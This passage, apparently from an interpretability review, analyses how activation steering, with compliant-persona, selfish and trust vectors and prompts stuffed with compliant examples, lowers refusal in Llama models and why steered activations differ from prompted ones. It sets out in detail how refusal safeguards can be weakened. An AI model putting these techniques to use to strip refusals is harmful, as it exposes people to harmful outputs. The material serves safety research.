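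Cheng and colleagues' method could also test whether a persona vector acts on refusal directly. They found that about 10% of the connections inside each model were enough to carry most of the refusal vector's effect. Researchers could let a user-persona vector act only through those connections. If the vector still changed refusal but no longer changed the model's answers about its user, that would be strong evidence for a direct effect.

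The third study changed refusal less directly, by steering the assistant's persona. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards a compliant persona cut its refusals from 97% to 2%, but only 42% of the steered replies counted as harmful. Another 56% were neither refusals nor harmful, typically because they were incoherent or off-topic. The compliant vector had a cosine similarity of just −0.18 with the refusal direction, so steering with it did not simply subtract that direction.

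The paper concludes that the model still computes a refusal but that the compliant persona stops the later layers from expressing it. The evidence for this is mixed. Removing the persona direction restored refusal to 97%, but the researchers removed it in the same layer where they had added it, which largely undoes the edit. Removing it two layers later restored refusal to 86%, while removing a random direction there did not restore any refusal. This is better evidence that the direction matters, though the added vector would still have been present in those activations.

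The researchers also added the refusal direction at an earlier layer, and only 3% of replies were refusals. They take this as a sign that the persona blocks refusal in later layers. But a judge that looked for usable harmful information found even less in these replies than in the original refusals. Many of these replies may have been broken text, or refusals that the search for stock phrases missed.

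To make the "compliant" vector, the researchers defined the opposite trait using instructions to refuse, evade questions and withhold information. The vector therefore already contrasted answering with refusing, which makes its effect on refusal less surprising. The conference abstract has a more modest conclusion, that personas "can condition refusal".

This still matters for user personas, because a vector meant to describe the user could also change the assistant. The researchers already built a second set of vectors for how the model responds to a *user* with a given trait, but in the refusal experiments they used it only when setting the size of the edits. Steering with both sets at equal size would show whether the user's persona affects refusal separately from the assistant's.

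### Activations that no text produces

Steering might also succeed because it puts the model in a state that no prompt could produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue mathematically in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that it nearly always does. A model accepts a limited number of prompts, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. The paper proves that adding a random vector, or one made by averaging differences, to one of these points has zero probability of landing exactly on another. Even if someone chose a vector that did land on one at a given token, the activations would almost surely differ at the next token.

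The theorem does not establish how much steering changes behaviour, because it applies equally to a negligible push and to one that ruins the output. Suppose that natural activations were the whole numbers on a line. Adding 0.001 to any of them would give a number that no prompt produces, but a later layer that responded only to the nearest whole number would behave exactly as before. Whether moving activations away from natural ones explains a change in refusal depends on how far steering moves them and how the later layers respond. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work how close steered activations are to natural ones.

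One experiment measured the distance between steered activations and those that prompts produce, in three models with up to about a billion parameters, using vectors for refusal and for an "evil" assistant persona. A search that tried every possible token, one position at a time, recovered the original prompts from natural activations. With steered activations, it found no match even for the first token. The nearest tokens still mostly spelled out the original prompt, so steering had moved the activations away from that prompt without bringing them close to another. But the search considered only prompts of the same length, so it could not have found a longer prompt that put a self-description before the request.

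A second experiment lengthened the prompt by adding sample exchanges in which the assistant complied with harmful requests. With enough of these examples, the model began to comply too, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Text and steering therefore produced similar behaviour through different internal states. The researchers did not test descriptions of the user, which might have a different effect.

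Mishra and colleagues conclude that prompting and steering are not equivalent, and criticise Bigelow and colleagues' account on those grounds. The two findings are compatible because different activations can produce the same probabilities, so an additive formula can describe a model's answers correctly even if a prompt and a steering vector change different things inside it.

Bigelow and colleagues also found that their formula fails when steering is too strong. Beyond a certain strength, steering no longer changed the belief in an orderly way, and the share of answers that matched the persona fell back towards 50%, which is chance on a yes-or-no question. This happened even when the prompt contained enough examples to settle the answer. The threshold varied between personas, so a steering coefficient that works for one trait may be too large for another.

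Something similar could happen to refusal. A large push might make a model that almost always refuses start answering, whatever the vector's meaning or sign, as random vectors sometimes do. Researchers could test this by using activations from a real conversation instead of artificial ones. They could take the activations at an introductory sentence from a conversation with an apparently benign user and copy them into the same position before a harmful request. If this lowered refusal as much as steering did, unusual activations would not be needed to explain the effect. However, the copied activations might still combine with the new request in a way that no ordinary prompt would.

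### Comparing the explanations

The explanations for steering's strength fare differently in the three main experiments that edited the model's view of its user.

| Experiment | Changed belief about the user | Direct effect on refusal | General disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish vector, Llama 2 13B | Possible, but adding the vectors for good traits did little | Likely, given the overlap with the refusal vector | Unlikely as the main cause, because adding and subtracting had opposite effects |
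| Intent edit, Llama 3.1 8B | Plausible, because similar edits changed answers about the user | Possible | Accounts for roughly a third of the drop in refusal, judging by random vectors |
| Trust vectors, Llama 3.1 70B | Plausible, but they may change obedience instead | Possible, as nobody compared them with the refusal direction in this model | Unlikely as the main cause, because trust and distrust had opposite effects |

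For Llama 2, the simplest explanation is that the model discounted claims of good character, while the selfish vector acted at least partly on refusal itself. If so, steering's larger effect on refusal is little evidence about which method changes the model's belief more. The intent edit is stronger evidence that the belief matters, but it wasn't compared with stated claims, so we can't conclude from it that editing the model's belief directly works better than trying to persuade the model.
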